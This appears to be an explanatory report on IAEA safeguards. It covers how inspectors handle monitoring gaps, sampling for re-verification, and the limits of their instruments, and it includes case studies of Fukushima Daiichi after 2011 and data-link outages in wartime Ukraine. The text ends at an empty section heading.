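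A monitoring gap matters only if it is long enough for someone to remove material unseen. If loading a cask and lifting it out takes at least two hours, nobody could have done it during a 40-minute gap when the pictures before and after show an idle crane. An 18-day gap is long enough to remove many casks.

Inspectors then check whether another measure covered the fuel, such as an intact seal on the only hatch or a radiation detector with a complete record of the only route out. This second measure has to cover every route for the whole gap, so a seal fitted on 10 March would leave a week uncovered. If the coverage is complete, the camera's result is still inconclusive, but continuity of knowledge is intact and inspectors don't have to recount the fuel.

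If no other safeguards measure covered the fuel during the gap, the IAEA can open an anomaly. Doing so does not imply wrongdoing, but the IAEA usually needs the state's help to resolve the anomaly. In 2019, it had to make additional efforts to get clarification or support from 21 states to resolve its questions. Those questions were of all kinds, and the IAEA does not say how many began with an equipment failure.

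Meanwhile, the IAEA applies compensating measures to stop the gap from growing. It can install a temporary camera, seal the crane or the hatch, schedule an extra inspection and ask the operator to postpone fuel transfers. These measures also make the recount valid, because without them the operator could move assemblies from the part of the pond the inspector has already checked to the part not yet checked, and the inspector would count them twice.

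Getting equipment to the site can take time. In 2019, the agency had trouble getting 14 per cent of its equipment shipments outside the European Union through customs. Five states also failed to give inspectors timely access, or the equipment or services they needed for planned work.

To re-verify the fuel, inspectors count the assemblies, compare them with the operator's current list and measure some or all of them. The IAEA's equipment handbook distinguishes three kinds of loss they may be looking for. A gross defect is a missing item, a partial defect is an item missing a fraction of its material, and a bias defect is a series of small losses over a long period. After a short gap at a fuel pond, inspectors mainly look for gross defects, because whole assemblies are the quickest thing to steal.

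Re-verification also has a deadline, because the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, according to an Argonne National Laboratory report on storing spent fuel for more than 50 years. The agency calls this amount a significant quantity, which is roughly enough that it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For a gap that begins on 3 March, the deadline is early June. If nobody notices the failure until the next quarterly visit, most of that time may already be gone. The IAEA can inspect less intensively in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

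If the results match the list, the inspector fits new seals and the agency can close the anomaly. Continuity of knowledge starts again from that date. Plants that handle powder or gas may have to wait for laboratory results. In 2019, the median time from taking a uranium sample to the final evaluation was 113 days.

Re-verification shows that the material is there now, but not what happened during the gap. This matters little for stored fuel, because an assembly that left the pond and came back intact still contains its plutonium. It matters much more for a factory such as the workshop at Karaj, where recounting uranium after the explosion could not have shown how many centrifuge parts the workshop had made.

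### How many assemblies to check

Inspectors can often measure a random sample instead of the whole inventory. If they check n of N assemblies, each missing assembly has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. An assembly counts as missing here if somebody has replaced it with a dummy. If d assemblies are missing, the chance that the sample includes none of them is approximately:

β = (1 − n/N)^d

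Solving for n gives the number of checks:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Inspectors choose d from the amount of plutonium they want to protect. A spent assembly from a boiling-water reactor typically holds about 1.4 kilograms of plutonium, so six hold a little over 8 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of overlooking all six, the calculation for the pond is:

n = 6,375 × (1 − 0.1^(1/6)) = 6,375 × 0.319 ≈ 2,032

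Inspectors would have to check almost a third of the assemblies. A pond with twice as many assemblies would need twice as many checks, because the six missing ones would make up half as large a share of the total.

The type of fuel makes a large difference because smaller items contain less plutonium. These shares all use a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the loss and typical plutonium contents:

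| Fuel | Items containing about 8 kg of plutonium | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water reactor assemblies | 2 | 68% |
| Boiling-water reactor assemblies | 6 | 32% |
| CANDU bundles | 110 | 2% |

The 10 per cent is the chance that inspectors would overlook a theft that had happened, not the chance that fuel is missing after a clean result. If they put the chance that six assemblies were gone at 1 in 1,000 before sampling, a clean sample would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

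The formula also assumes that checking a dummy always detects it. If the instrument detects only 90 per cent of dummies, inspectors need about 2,258 checks to keep the same 10 per cent risk. Inspectors must also choose what to check at random, and the operator must not learn the selection in time to rearrange the fuel.

Inspectors can do fewer checks if they accept a higher risk of overlooking the loss. At a 50 per cent risk, 696 checks are enough. This may be reasonable if other evidence covers most of the gap, or if a 50 per cent chance of getting caught would deter a state.

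### What the instruments can and cannot detect

An item count reveals an empty position but not a steel dummy shaped like a fuel assembly. To rule out dummies, inspectors look for signs of radiation from spent fuel.

The quickest method uses Cherenkov light. Gamma rays from the fuel knock electrons loose in the water, and those that travel faster than light does in water produce a blue and ultraviolet glow. An inspector stands on the bridge over the pond and points a viewer straight down at each assembly. The viewer amplifies the ultraviolet light, so the lights in the hall can stay on. Spent fuel shows a bright pattern in the gaps between its rods, and the pattern fades as the inspector moves to one side.

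A dummy assembly produces no Cherenkov light of its own, but gamma rays from neighbouring fuel can make the water around it glow, so the inspector has to check the pattern of the light as well as its brightness. Cloudy water, a cover or a second layer of fuel can block the view, and old fuel that spent little time in a reactor may be too faint to see. Digital viewers can record fainter light and compare its brightness with the value expected from the fuel's history. This comparison can reveal that about half of an assembly's rods have been replaced, but probably not that a few are missing.

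In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised a partly autonomous Cherenkov viewer for checking fuel stored underwater. It makes the checks more accurate, reduces the time staff spend near the fuel, and also works in covered ponds.

If the glow is too faint or the water too cloudy, inspectors can use a gamma attribute tester. They lower a shielded detector into the water above an assembly and look for the 662 keV gamma rays from caesium-137, which forms when uranium and plutonium split. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so a quarter of it remains after 60. An item that emits only cobalt-60 gamma rays is probably irradiated steel, such as a reactor component.

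The tester shows that an item has an attribute of spent fuel, but it does not measure plutonium. A different spent assembly put in the same position would also pass the test, so the inspector would have to check the serial number to detect the swap. The tester mainly measures the top of the assembly, so it may not show that rods are missing lower down. Gamma rays from neighbouring assemblies can also interfere with the measurement, in which case the operator may have to lift the assembly clear of its neighbours.

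If a Cherenkov check takes 30 seconds, 2,032 checks take about 17 hours. At five minutes each, the same number of gamma checks would take 169 hours, or 28 six-hour days. Inspectors would therefore save time by using the Cherenkov viewer first and keeping the gamma tester for assemblies with an unclear glow.

The IAEA uses passive gamma emission tomography to find individual missing rods. A ring of detectors around a fuel assembly records gamma rays from many angles, and software turns them into a cross-sectional image of the rods. In 2019, the agency used this method to verify spent fuel rods inside closed containers in ponds. The operator has to move each assembly or container into the ring, so the method is too slow for a whole pond. Rods near the centre are also harder to see, because the outer ones absorb much of their radiation.

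| Method | Can detect | Can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | An empty position | A dummy |
| Cherenkov viewer | A dummy assembly | A few missing rods |
| Gamma attribute tester | An item without fission products | A swap with other spent fuel |
| Gamma tomography | Individual missing rods | Small differences in plutonium content |

### Open ponds and closed casks

None of the pond-side checks works once fuel is in dry storage, because the fuel is sealed in a metal canister inside a thick metal or concrete shell, which blocks the view and most of the radiation. Argonne counts more than ten types of cask. Older designs hold as few as four assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, and newer ones hold up to 33, or up to 61 from a boiling-water reactor.

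At 1.4 kilograms of plutonium each, the 61 assemblies in a cask contain about 85 kilograms, which is more than ten significant quantities and far more than enough for a bomb. Because emptying a single cask would be enough, the number of missing items in the sampling formula is one. In a store of 100 casks, inspectors would have to check 90 to keep the risk of overlooking the emptied cask at 10 per cent, so sampling saves very little work.

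An operator must unbolt a cask lid under water or in a hot cell, a heavily shielded room with remote handling equipment. To open a welded canister, the operator has to cut it, then either weld it and test it for leaks again or replace it. Both jobs expose workers to radiation and risk damaging the fuel. Some stores have no pond or hot cell, so the operator would first have to move the cask to another site.

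The alternative is to measure neutrons and gamma rays outside the closed cask and compare them with a "fingerprint" taken on the day of loading. This is much easier than opening the cask, but the outer assemblies block much of the radiation from the inner ones, so removing one assembly near the centre may barely change the measurement. The fuel's radiation also changes over time. Most of its neutrons eventually come from curium-244, which has a half-life of about 18 years, so an untouched cask emits less than half as many neutrons after 20 years as it did at loading. The comparison is impossible if nobody recorded a fingerprint at loading.

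Argonne recommends fingerprints that remain usable for decades and casks designed to be easier to verify. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel Management* (2018) encourages designers to consider safeguards early, but it has no legal status unless a state adopts it. Even if new designs improve, casks already in use will be difficult to re-verify for decades.

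Inspectors can also check the container itself. Laser mapping, which the IAEA used on dry storage casks in Canada in 2024, compares a detailed scan of a cask's surface with an earlier one. A match is evidence that this is the same cask and that nobody has altered the scanned surface. The scan does not measure the fuel inside, so it helps only if the IAEA verified the contents before the operator closed the lid.

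### Dual containment and surveillance

Because casks are hard to re-verify, the IAEA often protects them with two independent measures, such as a seal on each lid and a camera over the hall. This is called dual containment and surveillance. If only one measure gives a conclusive result, the agency accepts that result and does not re-measure the fuel. The agency loses continuity of knowledge only if both measures fail for the same cask.

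The benefit is large over the life of a store. Take 100 casks over 20 years, or 80 quarterly inspection intervals. Assume that the camera has the 1.75 per cent chance of failure per interval found in the 1990s field test, and that each seal has a 0.5 per cent chance, which is only an illustration. The expected number of cask re-verifications over the 20 years would be:

| Protection | Expected re-verifications |
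|---|---|
| Camera only | 140 |
| Seals only | 40 |
| Camera and seals | 0.7 |

Each camera failure puts all 100 casks in doubt if the camera is the only measure, but only those whose seals also fail in the same interval if the casks are sealed as well. Electronic seals can reduce the number further because they log when they are opened, so an opening in January can be separated from a camera failure in March.

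These figures hold only if the two measures fail independently. If 1 in 100 camera failures came from an event that also destroyed every seal, such as a fire, the expected number would triple to about 2.1.

Accepting the seals' result is reasonable for the few weeks it takes to repair the camera, but if the camera stayed broken for years, the store would effectively lose its dual protection.

The agency developed or improved dual systems for dry stores in Pakistan and Canada in 2019 and approved one for a store in Brazil in the year to June 2025.

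### How often equipment failure has forced re-verification

No public count appears to exist. The IAEA publishes the number of cameras and seals it uses and a threshold for their availability, but not how many inconclusive results they produced or how many of those led to re-verification. The available figures mostly measure something else:

| Year | Published or reported information |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,133 cameras in use, about 28,200 seals verified and 1,983 inspections |
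| 2010 | Data on the verification of direct-use material discontinued |
| 2013 | States that delayed or limited inspectors' access |
| 2019 | Equipment availability above 99%; 21 states where resolving questions took extra effort |
| 2024–25 | Equipment availability above 99.9% |

Direct-use material can be made into a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. FDD, a research institute in Washington, reports the 2010 change (FDD 2017). It adds that the IAEA's annual implementation report no longer shows whether the agency met its inspection goals at individual facilities, although the agency's guidelines still set such goals.

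It also no longer separates quantity goals from timeliness goals, and a combined result could hide delay, which is often the main effect of a camera failure. If a camera fails in March and inspectors finish recounting the fuel in August, they can still show that none is missing, but they have missed the three-month goal.

The implementation reports are also hard to obtain. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency gave the 2019 report only to its member states. A copy that became public covers access, equipment and other difficulties in detail, but those sections don't include the number of surveillance failures or forced re-verifications. According to the same sections, the agency opened 89 internal reports on quality, safety and security events that year, but they don't specify how many involved monitoring equipment. Older restricted reports or audits may contain better figures.

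The availability figure is compatible with about six to about 500 camera failures a year, depending on what the IAEA counts as a use. If one failure in ten left material with no other protection, which is a guess, equipment failure would force between one re-verification every two years and 50 a year. Even 50 would be less than 2 per cent of the 3,136 field verifications in 2023. The IAEA would need to publish the real share of failures that leave material unprotected before anyone could narrow the range.

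The record at Karaj went missing after an explosion, and a natural disaster led to the long re-verification at Fukushima Daiichi, so the best-known cases did not begin with ordinary equipment faults. Public sources also contain much more about inspectors' access than about equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) described an implementation report that listed states delaying or limiting inspections. In 2019, three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities, and the IAEA could not verify material at a location in Libya. It also missed one planned verification at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea.

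In Iran, the main obstacle to re-verification since June 2025 has been denied access rather than equipment failure. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed facilities by 19 November 2026, although four Western states cited the Director General as saying that no technical reason prevented it. The agency does not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), Iran's ambassador argues that blaming Iran for the disrupted monitoring reverses cause and effect.

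## Fukushima Daiichi: losing and rebuilding monitoring at a whole site

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in north-eastern Japan. The IAEA's cameras there stopped working, and radiation and wreckage kept its inspectors away. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) calls this the only major nuclear accident at a site under full-scale safeguards. Ukraine's safeguards agreement came into force in 1998, 12 years after the Chernobyl accident, so the agency had no earlier case to learn from. Murray, Persin and colleagues work for the IAEA, Japan's nuclear regulator and TEPCO, the plant's operator, so their detailed account is not an independent judgement of how well the response worked.

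### What the IAEA lost

The site had six boiling-water reactors, a large common storage pond and a small building for dry casks. Together they held 14,633 fuel assemblies. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 partly melted. Unit 4 was down for maintenance with its whole core in its own storage pond, but an explosion damaged the building. The other facilities suffered only minor damage.

| Facility | Assemblies in core | Assemblies in pond or casks | Position in late 2026 |
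|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 400 | 392 | Removal from pond not started |
| Unit 2 | 548 | 615 | Removal from pond under way |
| Unit 3 | 548 | 566 | Pond fuel re-verified by 2021, core still inaccessible |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 1,535 | Re-verified by end of 2014 |
| Unit 5 | 548 | 994 | Pond re-verified in 2012, core in 2014 |
| Unit 6 | 764 | 940 | Re-verified in 2012 |
| Common pond | – | 6,375 | Re-verified in 2012 |
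| Cask building | – | 408 | Seals found intact in 2011, casks since moved |

The blackout outlasted the cameras' backup batteries, which normally last roughly 48 hours. A power cut across a whole site is a common-cause failure, so extra cameras would not have helped. The IAEA had seals on the reactor cores, but nobody could reach them to check whether they were intact. It therefore lost continuity of knowledge over all 14,633 assemblies.

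TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所における保障措置* (2018), a set of slides on safeguards at the plant, describes conditions in the less damaged buildings. The purification systems had stopped, which turned the water cloudy in the common pond and the ponds at Units 5 and 6, so an inspector at the edge could not have counted the fuel. The cranes and fuel-handling machines did not work either.

The broken cranes made the fuel hard to remove, as TEPCO argued to the IAEA at meetings held once or twice a month. For Units 1 to 4, the two sides agreed that following how conditions changed was enough for the time being. In the other buildings, they planned to get the cameras working, or seal the handling equipment, before anyone repaired the cranes. This order was sensible because a gap in the record is much more dangerous once somebody can lift fuel. But until inspectors returned, the IAEA had to rely largely on what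 TEPCO told it about the cranes and the radiation.

### Seven months without inspectors

The IAEA opened an anomaly for each facility on the site and drew up a plan to cover the ways somebody might divert the fuel. It also carried out extra inspections and visits elsewhere in Japan, presumably because anyone who stole spent fuel from Fukushima would have to extract the plutonium to make a weapon, which could leave traces at other sites. Analysts studied satellite images and public information about the plant. Satellites can photograph cranes, vehicles and casks outdoors, but not a pond under an intact roof.

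Inspectors returned on 5–7 October 2011, nearly seven months after the accident and well past the three-month goal for detecting a diversion of spent fuel. They visited Units 5 and 6, the common pond and the cask building. They also measured radiation around the site, which gave the IAEA its own evidence that Units 1 to 4 were too dangerous to enter.

The camera record was inconclusive at all three ponds. According to TEPCO, however, the seal on Unit 6's core was intact, and each of the nine casks still had at least one intact seal, although others had broken. These seals covered 1,172 assemblies, or 8 per cent of the site's fuel. Continuity of knowledge over those assemblies had survived the accident, but the IAEA could not know this until someone checked the seals. Unit 5's core had no seal because the reactor was open for maintenance.

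The inspectors replaced the cameras and, where they could, the seals, and left the unverified fuel under surveillance. The new cameras could show that nothing moved after October, but the IAEA had to check the fuel to establish that everything present in March was still there.

### The accessible fuel

Units 5 and 6, the common pond and the cask building held 10,029 assemblies, about 70 per cent of the total. The IAEA planned to re-verify them as soon as the water was clear and the handling equipment worked.

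Inspectors finished at the common pond in July 2012, having counted all 6,375 assemblies and checked each one for Cherenkov light. If each check took 30 seconds, this would have taken about 53 hours, compared with 17 for a random sample of about 2,000. The extra 36 hours is a modest amount of work to remove the sampling risk after such a long gap in monitoring.

Fresh fuel took more effort to verify. It has no Cherenkov glow, so inspectors identify it by serial number. At Unit 6 in August 2012 they could not read the numbers through binoculars, so they returned in October with an underwater camera. They checked Unit 5's pond that November.

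Inspectors could not verify Unit 5's core until TEPCO opened the reactor in December 2014. They then also used a gamma detector in the pond to check control rods and other items listed as non-fuel, presumably to confirm that none was fuel. With these checks, the IAEA had re-verified all the accessible fuel and resolved the anomalies at these four facilities within four years of the accident. Restoring a normal inspection schedule took longer. TEPCO reports quarterly inspections from 2012 and a return in February 2017 to Japan's usual arrangement, in which inspectors check the inventory once a year and make additional visits at random times.

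### Watching Units 1 to 3 from outside

Another 3,108 assemblies, about 20 per cent of the total, lay in the ponds of Units 1 to 4. The IAEA could re-verify them only as TEPCO removed them, which had to wait years for new cranes and buildings. Until then, the IAEA needed to know that nobody was removing fuel by some other route. The explosions had left the ponds at Units 1 and 3 exposed, and TEPCO had put up large cranes around the reactors that could in principle have lifted fuel out.

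The IAEA installed cameras on a hillside facing the reactors in 2014 and a purpose-built radiation monitor beside them in 2015. The monitor, called the Open-Air Spent Fuel Monitor, has two flat neutron detectors and two lanthanum bromide gamma detectors. It is meant to detect a bare fuel assembly being lifted out of a pond at Units 1, 2 or 3 and carried away. The cameras and the monitor both send data to the IAEA.

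Such a monitor can work at a distance because pond water absorbs most of the neutrons from the fuel, so the signal rises sharply when an assembly leaves the water. Suppose an assembly emits 100 million neutrons a second, a plausible figure for well-used fuel, and the detectors are 200 metres away. If the air had no effect, about 72 neutrons an hour would cross each square centimetre there, compared with about 20 from cosmic rays. A one-square-metre detector would register the difference within seconds. Lightly used fuel emits far fewer neutrons and would be harder to detect. Murray and colleagues do not give the actual distance or the smallest signal the monitor can detect.

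A heavy cask would hide the fuel's radiation from the monitor, but the cameras can show a cask on a crane. The monitor works in darkness and fog. Neither would reliably detect a shielded cask in thick fog, but loading the cask in a pond full of wreckage would be difficult.

Dismantling work keeps opening new removal routes out of the buildings, and the IAEA installs a camera on each one and services the cameras periodically. The equipment works outdoors or close to damaged reactors, but the agency does not appear to have published how often any of it fails or gives false alarms.

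Since January 2014, inspectors have also made short-notice visits to look for signs that anyone has diverted the inaccessible fuel and to check that the work in progress matches what TEPCO declared in advance. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), the Japanese regulator's annual safeguards report, says that cameras and radiation monitors still covered Units 1 to 3 continuously in 2025 and, together with extra measures that apply only at this site, confirmed that no undeclared nuclear material had left.

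### Fuel covered in rubble

TEPCO emptied Unit 4's pond first. Starting in November 2013, it loaded fuel into casks under water and drove them to the common pond. IAEA cameras recorded the casks leaving Unit 4 and then arriving and being unloaded at the common pond. Inspectors then verified the fuel in its new position. By the end of 2014, 1,355 assemblies had gone to the common pond and 180 unused ones to Unit 6, and the IAEA resolved the anomaly at Unit 4.

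Unit 3's 566 assemblies followed between April 2019 and February 2021, bringing the re-verified total to about 12,130, or 83 per cent of the site's fuel.

To make room for the arrivals in the common pond, TEPCO moved 1,625 of the pond's older assemblies into 28 dry casks. Inspectors cannot look inside a closed cask, so the IAEA applied a stricter check for missing rods before closure, using a digital Cherenkov viewer on rails. The viewer works from above, so inspectors could check the fuel after TEPCO had loaded it into the cask. With other instruments, TEPCO would have had to move each assembly to an underwater detector first.

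The fuel from Unit 3 was harder to check, because rubble and deposits blocked the Cherenkov light from some of the assemblies. The IAEA responded with a new handheld viewer, the XCVD, which combines several images to bring out faint light and stores them for later analysis. Inspectors viewed all the spent fuel with it, then used the slower gamma detector to look for fission products only in the assemblies whose light they could not see.

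Deposits had also made the serial numbers on some of Unit 3's fresh fuel illegible, even with an underwater camera. The IAEA modified its gamma detector to pick up uranium-235. Murray and colleagues write that the substitute methods give results considered equivalent to the normal ones. This seems generous for the fresh fuel, because detecting uranium-235 shows that an item is fuel but not which assembly it is. TEPCO later developed tools that remove the deposits, so the numbers are now legible.

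The XCVD has since become a standard instrument. In the year to June 2024, the IAEA authorised it for detecting partly emptied assemblies and bought or built more units for use around the world.

### The ponds at Units 1 and 2

Unit 2 had no hydrogen explosion, so its building is largely intact, but radiation around the pond is too high for people to work there. TEPCO cut an opening in the wall and brings the fuel out with remote-controlled cranes. Removal began on 2 June (TEPCO, 2026). By 21 October, TEPCO had taken out 126 of the 615 assemblies, and it then paused for annual equipment inspections. It expects to finish in fiscal year 2028, which ends in March 2029.

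Jiji Press' *TEPCO Starts Removing Spent Fuel from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor* (2026) reports that TEPCO had removed seven spent assemblies by mid-August, after removing all 28 unused ones. The October figure implies that it had removed 98 spent assemblies by then, or about 1.4 a day over the two months. At that pace, removing the remaining 489 would take just under a year of continuous work, so the schedule leaves room for long pauses.

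The operators trained with mock assemblies that match real ones almost exactly in shape and weight, according to *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026). This is not suspicious, but the mock assemblies would pass a simple item count as fuel. The IAEA plans to verify the assemblies from Unit 2 when they reach the common pond, and a Cherenkov or gamma check would reveal a mock one. The agency does not appear to have published how many of the 126 it has verified.

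Unit 1 is further behind. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tepco starts Fukushima defuel* reports that builders finished a large cover over the reactor in January 2026, but nobody has yet removed any of the 392 assemblies. In 2021, the plan was to start removing them in fiscal year 2027 or 2028. Rubble from the explosion also fell into Unit 1's pond, so inspectors may need the methods they used for Unit 3, or new ones. The Japanese regulator reports that safeguards equipment for fuel removal at both units was installed during 2025.

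### The melted cores

The melted cores once consisted of 1,496 assemblies, about 10 per cent of the total. The three reactors now contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). Inspectors can no longer count it as items, and its composition varies because the fuel melted together with steel and other materials. For now, the IAEA tries to maintain confidence that the debris is still inside the reactors, and it plans to apply safeguards to the material as TEPCO retrieves it.

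TEPCO has retrieved very little fuel debris. In 2021 it expected to take small samples from Unit 2 in about 2022, but it did not obtain the first until November 2024. American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025) reports that the second sample, from April 2025, weighed 0.187 grams. The two together weigh about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began surveying the inside of Unit 2 with a robotic arm. The survey should take about six months, and TEPCO expects to remove several more grams in 2027.

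By a rough estimate, these samples pose little diversion risk. Spent fuel typically contains 1.4 kilograms of plutonium per assembly, so the three cores contain about 2 tonnes. If that were spread evenly through the 880 tonnes of debris, each kilogram of debris would contain about 2.4 grams. The samples would contain about two milligrams of plutonium, and a thief would need more than three tonnes of debris to get 8 kilograms.

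Accounting for the debris will become a serious problem when retrieval reaches tonnes. If the IAEA's measurements of the 2 tonnes of plutonium in the debris were consistently 5 per cent too low, the total would be wrong by about 100 kilograms, more than 12 times the 8 kilograms whose diversion the agency aims to detect. Better instruments would narrow the error, but probably not to 8 kilograms, because the debris is so uneven. The IAEA will therefore have to rely heavily on monitoring every route by which debris can leave, much as it does with fuel in closed casks.

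Inspectors also have difficulty getting near the work. When they visited the planned retrieval point in Unit 2 in October 2020, they found high radiation and a risk of contamination. The regulator reports that Japan, the IAEA and TEPCO were still discussing safeguards for the trial retrievals in 2025. TEPCO also plans a store for the debris and a laboratory to analyse it, and both need their own safeguards arrangements.

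The debris also determines how long the anomalies stay open. Unit 3's pond has been empty since 2021, but its anomaly will stay open until the IAEA has also re-verified the material in the core. The same presumably applies to Units 1 and 2. If so, emptying their ponds will raise the re-verified share of the site's fuel to about 90 per cent but close none of the anomalies. All three could easily stay open for decades.

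The IAEA has been using this experience to develop guidelines for applying safeguards at facilities after an accident. Experts met three times, starting in October 2022, and finished a draft in 2024. It was still under review in mid-2025, and the agency does not appear to have published it since.

### What depended on Japan's cooperation

The IAEA could have studied satellite images and public information without Japan's help. It also had a legal right to visit the site at short notice under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than standard safeguards do. But visits under the protocol must not be mechanistic or systematic, so inspectors could not use them to check the same few buildings repeatedly.

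Japan solved this by inviting the IAEA to make routine visits under Article 8 of the protocol, which lets a state offer more access than it has to. Japan and the IAEA agreed on a list of buildings and locations in advance so that inspectors could get in quickly. The IAEA can also name a location outside the list on the day of the visit, although safety checks may delay access to places that inspectors have never entered. The IAEA also keeps its ordinary rights under the protocol.

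Most of the other measures needed cooperation too. TEPCO made it possible to install equipment on the hillside and inside damaged buildings. Every month it gives the IAEA a schedule of construction, crane maintenance and cask movements. It also shares radiation surveys and video from its robots inside the reactors. In May 2012, Japan and the IAEA set up a task force that includes TEPCO and Japanese technical organisations. The task force met about every six months over the following years. Japan also pays for an expert at the IAEA who works on safeguards at the site.

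The agency therefore depends on the operator for much of what it knows about Units 1 to 3. It can compare a declared crane movement with its own pictures, or visit a building to check the work against the schedule, but it has no comparable way to check a robot's video from inside a reactor that inspectors cannot enter.

The IAEA has nevertheless concluded every year since 2004 that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities (Shimizu, June 2026, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). This includes 2011, when inspectors could not reach the site for most of the year. By contrast, the IAEA's statement for 2025, as summarised by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, drew no conclusion about the nuclear material at some of the Iranian facilities attacked that June, because the IAEA could not verify the material there.

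Inspectors could not reach the material in either case, but the risk was much greater in Iran. The unverified material there includes highly enriched uranium, which is much closer to weapons use than spent fuel and much easier to carry. At Fukushima, the fuel was too radioactive to approach, most of it required heavy equipment to lift, and Japan helped the IAEA monitor every route out.

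## Ukraine: interrupted data transmission in wartime

In Ukraine in 2022, most of the IAEA's equipment apparently kept recording, unlike its cameras at Fukushima, but the data stopped reaching Vienna. Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl (Chernobyl) site on 24 February and Zaporizhzhya, Ukraine's largest nuclear power plant, on 4 March. The IAEA lost its data links to both sites, and its inspectors could not reach Chornobyl for two months or Zaporizhzhya for six.

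The IAEA applies safeguards at 35 nuclear facilities in Ukraine and at more than a dozen places with smaller amounts of material. Most of the work is at four power plants, which have 15 reactors between them, and at Chornobyl, which has three shut-down reactors, the one wrecked in 1986 and two facilities that process and store spent fuel. In its first summary report on the war, the agency says that all the plants and their fuel stores have remote data transmission, and that it can inspect less often while the links work. When the links failed, the agency had more reason to send inspectors at a time when it was harder to get them in.

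### When the data stopped

Grossi announced on 8 March 2022, in the IAEA's *Update 15* (2022), that data from Chornobyl had stopped arriving. The next day, in *Update 16* (2022), he said that data from Zaporizhzhya had also stopped arriving in recent days and that the reason was unclear.

Chornobyl lost its grid power on 9 March, but this cannot have been the original cause of the interruption, because data transmission had already stopped. The summary report dates the interruption to 27 February. An IAEA statement from June gives 24 February, but the later date is probably right, because the statement mentions the interruption only in passing, in a text about a separate network that measures radiation around the site.

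The data links from Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya were both down on 10 March, according to the IAEA's *Update 17* (2022), and Ukraine's nuclear regulator lost all contact with Chornobyl that day. About a day later, the IAEA Bulletin reported that Zaporizhzhya was back online but that the South Ukraine plant had intermittent problems. Russian forces had not occupied South Ukraine, so an unreliable link was not in itself evidence that an occupier had interfered.

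Data transmission from Chornobyl did not resume until IAEA staff arrived on 26 April, almost four weeks after the Russian withdrawal. By early May, they had restored the links to all but one facility there. The IAEA's *Update 75* (2022), from about 10 May, reported that data was arriving in full from every connected site in Ukraine. Full transmission lasted less than three weeks. Zaporizhzhya was offline again for 19 of the 32 days from 30 May to 1 July, and two Chornobyl facilities stopped transmitting in June.

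| Outage in 2022 | Cause the IAEA gave | Kept recording? | Stored data recovered? | Material re-verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl, 27 February to about 10 May | Unclear at first, later local phone and mobile networks | Apparently | Yes | Yes, on 26–27 April |
| Zaporizhzhya, early March to about 11 March | Unclear at first, later local networks | Apparently | Probably | No access |
| South Ukraine, intermittent around 11 March | None | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
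| Zaporizhzhya, 30 May to 12 June | "Technical", later local networks | Yes | Yes | No access |
| Zaporizhzhya, 25 June to 1 July | Plant's communication systems | Not reported | Not reported | No access |
| Two Chornobyl facilities, from June | Probably a fault in IAEA equipment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The summary report describes interruptions of several days at one unnamed facility, after which the IAEA recovered all the data and re-established continuity of knowledge. This probably refers to Zaporizhzhya in March, which fits the description best.

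The last outage in the table had ended by early September. The IAEA (2022) reported to its Board of Governors that all data from all sites could be transmitted from 6 September to 9 November 2022. The IAEA (2025) reported the same for 31 May to 29 August 2025. These periods total only about five months, so they do not rule out other interruptions since 2022.

### Communications failed more often than power

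In September 2022, the IAEA's second summary report (2022) attributed the interruptions at Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya to local mobile and landline providers. That explanation does not cover every case. In June, the IAEA's *Update 84* (2022) had attributed the second summer outage at Zaporizhzhya to the plant's own communication systems, and the partial loss at Chornobyl to an apparent fault in safeguards equipment. Technicians in Vienna made the Zaporizhzhya diagnosis without access to the site, and the agency has not published the evidence for it.

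Even if a provider's service failed, the cause is unclear. Shelling could have cut a cable, a mobile mast could have lost power, or somebody could have ordered the provider to disconnect the plant. The best evidence against a deliberate attempt to hide something is that the cameras at Zaporizhzhya kept recording from 30 May to 12 June and the IAEA later got the pictures. Anyone planning to remove fuel unseen would have had to stop the cameras as well as the link. This argument is weaker for the week from 25 June, because the agency has not reported whether it recovered that data.

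Power cuts did little to interrupt data transmission. The Zaporizhzhya plant lost all off-site power four times between 6 September and 9 November 2022, yet the IAEA reported no loss of transmission. On 4 July 2025, the plant lost off-site power for the ninth time since the invasion, again without losing any safeguards data. Its diesel generators ran for almost four hours that day. Without them, a typical camera server's 48-hour battery would still have covered the outage, but not one lasting several days. The UK Government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026), a statement to the Board of Governors, describes repeated damage to the power lines and substations on which the country's plants depend.

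### How local storage limited the loss

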